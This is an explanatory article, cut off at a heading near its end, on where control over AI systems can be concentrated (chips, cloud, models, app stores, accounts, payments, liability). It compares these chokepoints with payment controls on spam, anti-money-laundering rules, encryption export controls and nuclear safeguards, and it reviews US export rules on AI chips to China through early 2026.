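# Chokepoints in AI deployment: where control over AI systems can be concentrated, and how far it can be relied on

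## What is a chokepoint, and where are they in AI?

A chokepoint, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), is a stage that many uses of AI must pass through and that few organisations control. The term comes from military geography, where it means a strait or mountain pass that a small force can hold. An AI service needs specialised chips, a data centre to house them, a trained model, a way to reach its users and usually a way to charge them, and at each of these stages some company can refuse to provide what the service needs. This interests governments because a company that rents out computers has an address, lawyers and a lot to lose, while a person who uses AI to run a fraud may be anonymous, abroad and without money to seize.

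Having only a few suppliers sometimes makes control possible, but doesn't guarantee it. A supplier may not know or want to know what its customers are doing, and the customers it turns away may find another supplier within the hour.

### One product, from the chip to the subscriber

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, is a good example because so much about its suppliers is public. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article written when ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4, describes four layers: the application on the screen, the model behind it, the Microsoft cloud service (Azure) that hosted the model, and the chips, which Nvidia designed and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made. Making the smallest chips in turn requires photolithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can provide, at up to $200 million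 each.

The chips supply processing power, or compute, which AI uses for training and inference. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that a model learns from its data. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Governments usually control the supply of chips through export controls, laws that require a licence before goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or persons.

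Next comes the data centre, which a developer often rents. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026, to map who supplies, funds and works with whom in AI. It shows OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud as well as Microsoft, so the picture of ChatGPT running on Microsoft's computers is out of date. However, OpenAI also committed in October 2025 to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services. A refusal by Microsoft alone would therefore hurt OpenAI less now than in the days of GPT-4, but it would still do serious harm.

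The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use in a product or service is its deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but in other cases the developer and deployer are different organisations. Cen and colleagues list IBM as renting models from OpenAI for its clients' applications, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as accessing OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. Either OpenAI or Microsoft could have refused ByteDance, though OpenAI may have known less about ByteDance than Microsoft did.

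ChatGPT runs on hosted models, which users reach over the internet while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with a copy can run it. This difference matters at every later stage because the developer of a hosted model can cut off a user by closing their account, but people running their own copy of an open-weight model don't need an account with its developer.

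Several more gates lie between the model and the user. The application arrives through a website or through Apple's or Google's app store. The user opens an account, which may require only an email address or may be subject to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a duty familiar from banking to verify a customer's identity, and often its ownership and its purpose in using the service. A subscription payment then passes through a card network, a payment processor and a bank. These firms, like web hosts and cloud providers, are intermediaries, meaning that they supply something a wrongdoer needs without doing the wrong themselves. The user may also be an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or buying goods with little human direction. When an agent runs the session and spends the money, it is less clear whose name belongs on the account.

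At the last stage, someone may be held liable for harm. One document in Cen and colleagues' dataset reports that the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI directly liable for copyright infringement in the training and output of two of its models. Liability, when it works, gives a company in the chain a reason to use the power it already has, whereas control at the other stages comes from withholding a supply.

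### When the law should enlist a gatekeeper

Lawyers worked on this problem well before there were chatbots. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He gave the name gatekeeper liability to the case where such people can disrupt the misconduct by withdrawing their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought it proper to compel them. In paraphrase:

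1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it unprompted.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they might shop.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose OpenAI closes the account of a man who uses ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails. He can open an account with a competitor and keep sending them. A single company, however diligent, cannot meet this condition unless its rivals are just as diligent or its product has no substitute.

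Kraakman also weighed the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper with new duties will treat its honest customers differently too. He distinguished kinds of gatekeeper by what the job demands, and his categories, which Zittrain summarises, carry over to AI fairly well. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, much as a chip seller checks a buyer against a list of banned companies. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client and can monitor and steer what the client does. Among the companies behind ChatGPT, only OpenAI could be a chaperone, because the conversations pass through its systems in readable form. A chip maker does not have the information it would need for that role.

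### What makes compute governable

Kraakman's conditions apply to any trade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors were then at OpenAI, looks specifically at the inputs to AI and argues that four properties make compute easier to control than the others.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and the data centre's heavy power use is hard to hide. It is excludable because a seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas a file can be copied without its owner losing anything. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and work out how many operations a second they perform. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated and inelastic, since newcomers face high barriers and existing suppliers cannot raise output quickly. For example,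 ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues then rated the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model, on the same four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
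| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row is the most relevant to how people use AI. Few organisations can produce a leading model, so supply is as concentrated as it is for chips, but copies of the finished model are hard to detect and count. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did. The owner may publish the model, or someone may steal it.

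For this reason, the four properties are more useful for controlling training than for controlling use. Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance "will be less effective at governing small deployments", especially where the weights are easy to obtain. They take this as a reason to regulate development as well as deployment, but it could equally be a reason to look for chokepoints further down the chain, nearer the user. In deployment, the owners of chips and data centres can identify the actors with the largest capacity for inference, such as a company that serves millions of people. This kind of control misses a gang with one rented server, and the falling cost of training is likely to enlarge the group it misses.

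### Five tests

Kraakman's first condition, that ordinary penalties have failed, determines whether to enlist a gatekeeper at all. His other three conditions, combined with the properties of compute, give five tests for any stage.

Coverage is the share of AI use that passes through the stage, regardless of how many suppliers it has. Nearly every chatbot runs on advanced chips, so coverage there is close to complete. Coverage is lower for payments, because a free chatbot takes no payments from its users that a bank could block.

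Visibility is how much the controller can see of the use in question. It covers detectability, quantifiability and Kraakman's requirement that detection be possible at reasonable cost. Seeing the machine is separate from seeing its use, and a company may be able to do one without the other. For example, a data centre is visible from the road and even from orbit, but nobody can tell from the outside whether its chips are drafting school essays or fraudulent invoices.

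A controller also needs the power to act, meaning the ability to stop the use in time. This depends partly on whether the thing supplied is needed once or continuously. Nvidia can refuse to sell the next chip, but it does not ordinarily switch off the ones it has sold. A supplier of training data has even less power over the current model, which has already been trained on that data. By contrast, a hosted model needs cloud service every second, and a user needs an account at every session.

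The fourth test is displacement, which is when a blocked user moves to another supplier, country or method. Kraakman's third condition includes the same factor, under the wrongdoer's market alternatives. Both the speed of the move and how much worse off it leaves the user matter. Blocking a ChatGPT subscriber may set them back an afternoon, while cutting a country off from ASML's machines may set it back many years.

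The last is incentive, meaning whether the controller has reason to act when acting costs it money. The network that Cen and colleagues assembled gives some reason for doubt, because suppliers in it often own part of their customers. Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider, had invested more than $13 billion in the company, and the dataset shows an investment link between the two in all 48 months it covers. Nvidia supplied 100,000 chips for the Colossus computer of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and then invested in xAI as well. ASML led a funding round for the French developer Mistral AI that left ASML with about 11 percent of the company. A supplier that refuses to serve a customer it partly owns loses money on both the sale and its shares. That does not prove that such suppliers will fail to act, but it is the situation Kraakman had in mind when he wrote of inadequate private incentives.

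### How concentrated each stage is

A few companies dominate the chip stage, though the market-share figures are getting old. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from 2020 to 2023 in which Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the design market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind that AI mostly uses. In the same figures, TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share at 80 to 95 percent and reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing.

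For something current and comparable across stages there is the network of Cen and colleagues. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To compute it, take each company's share, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same index. Four companies with a quarter each have an index of 0.25 and a reciprocal of 4. If one of them has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the index is 0.52 and the reciprocal is 1.9. The reciprocal is 18.4 for the 740 companies in chips and other compute, 27.6 for the 1,204 in models and 38.2 for the 559 in data. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 85.5 percent of the ties in compute, 84.6 percent in models and 71.1 percent in data.

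| Stage | Who can refuse | What they can refuse | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia; governments, by export control | New machines and new chips | Equivalent to 18.4 equal companies, together with other compute; one maker of the key machines as of 2024 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller cloud firms | Rented compute for training or inference | Three dominant firms; no index separate from chips |
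| Trained models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers | Access to a hosted model; publication of weights | Equivalent to 27.6 equal companies |
| Route to users | Apple and Google; web hosts | A place in the app store; a website | Two stores on most phones, many web hosts |
| Accounts | Developers, deployers, firms that check identity | An account | Dispersed; each service largely sets its own checks |
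| Payment | Card networks, processors, banks | The means to charge a customer | Few card networks, many banks |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures; insurers | Immunity from claims; insurance cover | Not a market |

The index values need some caution because they are based on shares of documented relationships, not of revenue. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show more concentration. They began their search from 36 model providers, so coverage is best near those companies, and they give no separate figures for app stores, payment or identity checks. They checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 right in every field and one with the wrong status. For the other four, the source was gone or could not be checked.

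The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but the evidence for this is less clear. The share of the top tenth has gone up since the end of 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But the reciprocal of the index has also drifted upward, which by the paper's own definition means a more equal spread. A likely explanation is that many small companies have joined, which raises the first two measures even if no large company has gained more control.

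A company's number of ties can also be a misleading measure of its importance. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses, has the eighth most ties in the whole network, but a person can misuse a chatbot without dealing with Snowflake. TSMC is not in the top fifteen, but it ranks first when Cen and colleagues order suppliers by how far upstream they are, meaning how much others depend on them rather than the reverse. A supplier with a few ties that are hard to replace is a better chokepoint than one with many ties that its customers could do without.

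Even TSMC passes only some of the tests. Its coverage is very high and it would be slow to displace, but it cannot see what anyone asks ChatGPT, and if it refused to make more chips, the existing ones would keep running. OpenAI, by contrast, can examine a conversation and close the account the same day, but the user can switch to another provider. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and Together AI, which rents out computers to run open-weight models, are both among the fifteen companies with the most supply ties in the network.

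## How well did control through intermediaries work for earlier technologies?

Writers on AI governance often draw on four earlier attempts to deal with customers who lose one supplier and find another. Card networks cut off merchants who advertised by spam. Banks check their customers for signs of money laundering. The United States restricted exports of encryption software, and international inspectors keep account of the world's civilian uranium and plutonium. One of these efforts nearly shut down a criminal trade, while the US government largely abandoned another.

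### Payments and spam

Around 2010, most work against spam email went into filtering messages and taking down websites. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the trade from the message to the parcel to find the stage where sellers had the fewest alternatives. Spammers usually advertised on commission for an affiliate program, an organisation that supplied the online shop, took payment and arranged delivery. In one case, a network of hacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The shop had a Russian web address, a machine in Brazil served its pages, the payment page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

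The researchers collected almost 969 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their automated browsers visited the domains behind more than 98 percent of them. They kept the shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and traced these to 45 affiliate programs. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the card issuer told the researchers which bank handled each shop's payments.

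There were only 13 such banks, and three of them served the programs advertised in over 95 percent of the spam. That figure doesn't measure revenue, and it assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions.

The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace as well as few. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company registering almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks. Over the next four months, the researchers saw many programs change banks, but only one bank appeared that they had not already identified. They concluded that payment was the weakest link, though nobody had yet tried to disrupt it on any scale.

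*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study with several of the same researchers, describes how brand owners soon began to act against counterfeit sellers through the card networks. A card payment involves a cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a network such as Visa, the merchant, and the merchant's own bank, known as the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank must pay for refunds if the merchant disappears, so it commonly holds back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months. Under new arrangements, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit from a site and give the evidence to the card network, which then traced the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines.

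Over two years, McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 programs, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. To see how this affected the seller, for every account that had gone out of use, they looked at the next order from the same program. The percentages below come from their counts.

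| Next order from the same program | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

For the two trades together, 69 percent of the accounts with complaints were followed by a purchase through a different bank and 21 percent by no further purchase, compared with 18 percent for accounts without complaints. A complaint therefore usually forced the seller to change banks but did not usually end the business. Changing banks could cost the seller the money held by the old bank, in many cases more than $1 million. Among sellers of medicines, purchases were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one. For software,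 38 percent of the accounts with complaints led to no further purchase, but that is only six accounts, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

The stronger evidence on software comes from the sellers themselves. One large manufacturer had complained about all the programs selling counterfeit software and pursued each new account they opened. In late November 2011, one program told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to process payments. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's name for this kind of software. This was not quite true, because two programs had kept their banks by removing the manufacturer's products and selling counterfeits of other brands, which only the owners of those brands could complain about.

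The trade in medicines was larger and richer, and the complaints against it were less complete. Some programs kept accounts at several banks at once, so that losing one did not stop sales. To catch undercover buyers, sellers telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of their identity card, but this drove away real customers too. One advertiser estimated that only about 10 percent of his orders still went through. Sellers also lied about what they sold, and the share of medicine sales under a false merchandise code rose from roughly 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent in the last two months of the study. One program that sold software ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.

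Specialist firms then sold this kind of evasion as a service. In a later study, McCoy and three co-authors found firms that set up shell companies and bank accounts for sellers of counterfeits and tried to block people making test purchases, according to *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, an account by the conference organiser APWG.

Even if a seller finds another way to take money, customers may not use it. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) uses a leaked database, covering July 2014 to July 2016, from VDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, VDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Some of them may have gone to a competitor, so VDOS's loss does not necessarily mean that attacks fell.

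The comparison with AI works best for someone who openly sells an illegal AI service, because an investigator can buy the service and trace the seller's bank. It works badly for someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because his subscription payment looks like everybody else's and a test purchase from the chatbot's developer would not reveal him. A person running an open-weight model at home pays nothing for the model. Pressure on banks can also affect lawful merchants, which was the complaint against Operation Choke Point, an American programme that began in 2013.

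### Money laundering

The spam merchants depended on a small set of banks that would take risky customers, but a money launderer can try almost any bank, so governments have put duties on all of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the American system and proposes a version of it for companies that rent out computing power. A bank must carry out a know-your-customer check, look harder at risky customers, keep watching their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

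If a restaurant with 40 seats deposits $30,000 in cash every night, its bank files a suspicious-activity report without having to prove a crime. The bank must keep the report secret from the restaurant, and investigators can look it up and decide whether to act. In Kraakman's terms, the bank is mainly a whistleblower, and how much its report achieves depends on whether somebody reads it.

The United States had reporting rules from 1972, but few banks complied before regulators began enforcing them in 1985. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers with $27,000 to deposit made three deposits of $9,000, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in itself. Other customers hid behind shell companies, and from January 2024 a FinCEN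 rule required companies to name the people who control them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule.

The best-known estimate of the results of anti-money-laundering policy, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is discouraging. It put the money laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion and judged that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of criminal money in the financial system, probably around 0.2 percent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Ronald Pol, a researcher and one of the policy's sharpest critics, argued in 2020 that its effect on criminal finances was below 0.1 percent.

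These estimates disagree partly because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the total has to be estimated from surveys, drug prices and guesswork. Police also seize some money through investigations that did not depend on a bank's report, and counting all of it overstates how well the system works. On the other hand, a seizure rate misses the crimes that people did not attempt because the money would have been hard to use, and the fees that launderers charge, which make crime less profitable. Defenders of the system can reasonably say that a low seizure rate does not prove a low deterrent effect, but they have no good measurement of that effect.

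The costs are easier to see. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers more than work against money laundering. Even so, the total is far larger than 0.2 percent of $1.6 trillion, which is about $3 billion. Banks also have reason to file too many reports, because they risk a fine for failing to file one and seldom suffer for filing a useless one.

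The most determined users bypass the banks. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* describes North Korean hackers turning stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money through Chinese brokers who work outside the main exchanges. American prosecutors charged a North Korean banker and three such brokers in 2023.

Egan and Heim expect structuring to reappear in AI, with a developer splitting a large training job into pieces that each fall below the reporting threshold. The comparison with banking slightly overstates how easy this would be. Cash keeps its value when a customer divides it between banks, but the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so splitting the run between distant data centres slows it down. The comparison fits well for the use of a finished model, since someone who wants 10,000 fraudulent letters can request 100 from each of 100 accounts without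 any loss of quality.

Banks also have an advantage that a cloud company may lack, because a payment is itself evidence. A bank sees the amount, the date and often the other party. A cloud company knows who pays and for how many hours, but not necessarily what the customer is using the chips for.

### Encryption

Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and a company generally needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The government was using software companies as its gatekeepers. From 1992 it let them export products with short keys fairly easily. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and for a key of n bits an eavesdropper has

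2ⁿ

possibilities to try. With 40 bits that is about 1.1 trillion, which was already within reach of a determined amateur. With 128 bits it is about 3 × 10³⁸, which no computer can search. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered a 128-bit edition at home and a 40-bit edition abroad. In 1995 a French student used spare computers at his research institute and elsewhere to break a message from the weaker edition in about eight days.

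Strong encryption had left the country by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Export rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the source code, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages. Foreign companies also wrote their own products. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

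The US government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder export rules in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. The spread of encryption software was one of several reasons for these changes. American companies were also losing sales to foreign ones and lobbied hard, and litigants had persuaded some judges that the First Amendment protects source code as speech.

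The controls had an effect for most of a decade, but mostly on people the government wasn't worried about. Companies like Netscape obeyed the law, so ordinary users abroad got weak security, while a criminal or a foreign spy could download PGP. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

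Gretzinger's opinion essay *The Chip, Not the Code* uses this history to separate the parts of AI that governments can control from the parts they cannot. He argues that encryption escaped control because it is mathematics and can be copied for free, and that model weights will escape in the same way because they are a file. He also argues, as Sastry and colleagues did, that governments can count and withhold chips.

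This seems right for published weights. No one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, just as no one can recall PGP. However, PGP ran on a 1991 home computer, while the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so a government that has lost control of the file may still have some influence over who can run it. The comparison with encryption is even weaker for hosted models, because users never receive the file.

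A competent programmer could write an encryption program from published papers, but Gretzinger estimates that training a new leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, wired together and running for months. He concludes that restricting training works, though he doesn't measure the effect in his essay. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese organisations could use export-controlled American chips by renting them through the cloud, without the chips crossing a border.

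### Nuclear material

If chips are the part of AI that a government can count, the obvious model is the control of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not divert material from their power stations and laboratories.

The physics of nuclear weapons makes the inspectors' job much easier. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country has to make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it chemically, and it has to enrich uranium in a specialised plant. Both materials give off radiation in a recognisable pattern, so an instrument can often identify them through the wall of a container. The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched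 uranium.

The basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. This difference is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Measurement error becomes serious in a big plant. One that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

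Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspections are only part of the reason the number stayed lower, since military alliances, cost and political pressure also held countries back. Inspections and treaties have also failed at times. Inspectors had been checking the material that Iraq declared, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had also run a secret enrichment programme at undeclared sites. In response, the IAEA adopted an agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

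In one way chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which can stick to the inside of pipes. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector in a data centre could in principle get an exact count.

AI chips are hard to track partly because there are so many of them. xAI's Colossus alone has 100,000. If inspectors kept track of 99 percent of a million chips, 10,000 would be missing, which may be too few to train a leading model but is plenty to run finished ones. Egan and Heim don't regard a small number of chips in the wrong hands as a strategic concern, though they point out that a buyer can combine individual chips into a larger system. There is no obvious equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold, and any number an agency picked would need to fall as training became more efficient. A hidden chip also emits no radiation that would help inspectors find it.

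The larger difference is that an inspector can tell ordinary nuclear fuel from bomb material by measuring it, whereas the same chip can help to design a medicine or a virus. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a weapon typically uses about 90 percent. Whatever the chips produce can also be copied. A country that diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium has 8 kilograms less in its stock, but copying a model's weights out of a data centre doesn't change the number of chips there.

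IAEA inspectors also rely on a right of access that governments granted by treaty, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. No treaty gives anyone a comparable right to count AI chips.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Coverage | Visibility | Power to act | Displacement | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit software sales | High; most buyers paid by card | High, through test purchases | Account usually gone within 30 days | Slow and expensive | High; the brand owner was losing sales |
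| Money laundering | High at banks, low outside them | Partial; the payment is visible but its origin may not be | A bank can refuse service or report | Easy for skilled launderers | Comes mostly from fear of fines |
| Encryption exports | Low once copies were abroad | Low for downloads | None over existing copies | Almost free | Companies wanted to export |
| Nuclear material | High at declared sites | High at declared sites | Depends on governments | Slow, costly and hard to hide | Strong for most governments |

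The cases differ most clearly in displacement, which depends on how long something takes to replace compared with how long it takes to remove. If an account lasts d days before someone closes it and takes r days to replace, the seller is in business for a share d / (d + r) of the time. With an account that lasts 30 days and takes 15 to replace, the seller can trade two-thirds of the time. Losing a web domain that lasts 30 days and takes ten minutes to replace barely interrupts the business. Some sellers of medicines kept accounts at several banks, because having a spare account brings r close to zero. The software manufacturer countered this by targeting every account, including the new ones.

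Visibility also mattered. The controls that worked well had an easy way to tell unlawful cases from lawful ones, such as a test purchase or a radiation detector. Banks have no such test for a deposit, so they file large numbers of reports that other people must sort through.

Banks could control merchants because a merchant needs its bank for every sale, whereas a person who has downloaded PGP needs nothing more from its author. Coverage was high at first in most of these trades, so the outcome depended on whether it stayed high once the controls began to hurt. Few buyers of counterfeit software switched to Bitcoin, so sellers who could no longer take card payments lost most of their market.

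Incentive explains a difference between the sellers of medicines and the sellers of software that the other four tests cannot. Both used the same card networks and some of the same banks, and it was equally possible to close either group's accounts. But only the software sellers faced an opponent that was losing money to them and willing to complain about every account they opened.

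## How far can governments control who gets AI chips?

Chip controls, like the campaign against counterfeit software, depend on the target taking a long time to replace what it has lost. The software sellers had to replace a bank account, whereas China would have to replace ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from getting these companies' best products. The controls have made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China but have not kept them out. By late 2026, the Chinese government, rather than the American one, was holding back the largest known shipment.

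### From the lithography machine to the server

Besides ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and Nvidia's designs, an AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC or a subcontractor joins the chip and the memory in one package. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then mount the packages, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies directly or through resellers. The number of firms grows at nearly every step. A government can monitor one maker of lithography machines, but not every reseller in Singapore and Malaysia. Much of the known smuggling has gone through resellers.

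Most of this chain lies outside the United States. American law applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so the rule can cover practically every advanced chip. The version for AI chips, introduced in October 2022, applies to chips that exceed a performance limit and are going to a listed country or to a company headquartered in one. TSMC obeys because it could not run its factories for long without American suppliers. With ASML, Washington has relied more on persuading the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship its most advanced machines to China.

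### The rules since October 2022

The performance limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

| Date | Change in the American rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
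| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters; new limit on performance per area of chip | Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 |
| January 2025 | Licences and caps for most of the world | The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Washington relented in July; Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Large approvals, few deliveries |

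A chip designer can see from a published limit exactly what it may still sell, and Nvidia twice produced a chip that fell just under the limit. Politics also made the rules unstable. The worldwide rule came out a week before President Biden left office, and Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) noted at the time that it allowed 120 days for comments and changes. A foreign buyer or a Chinese planner could reasonably expect any American rule to last a year or two.

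### The conditions on the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, made the legal change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau had presumed it would deny applications to send such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States. AMD's competing MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well above the limit.

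The change covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. They also incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The tariff gives the US government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to police. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere.

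The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau is also capped at 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The count runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it never falls, even after American buyers switch to better chips. The cap keeps China behind the United States in each model of chip, but it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy.

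The written rules require extensive customer checks. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. It must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose parent company is. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's approval to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

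Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, through a seller that wants the sale. The laboratory can establish that a chip is an H200 but not who will use it. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing. New York Times reporters visited and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Corporate records tied New Matrix's owners to an investment firm already under American restrictions, and two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front. That reporters could discover the empty building with a visit suggests that the government's own checks were weak.

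### What reached China

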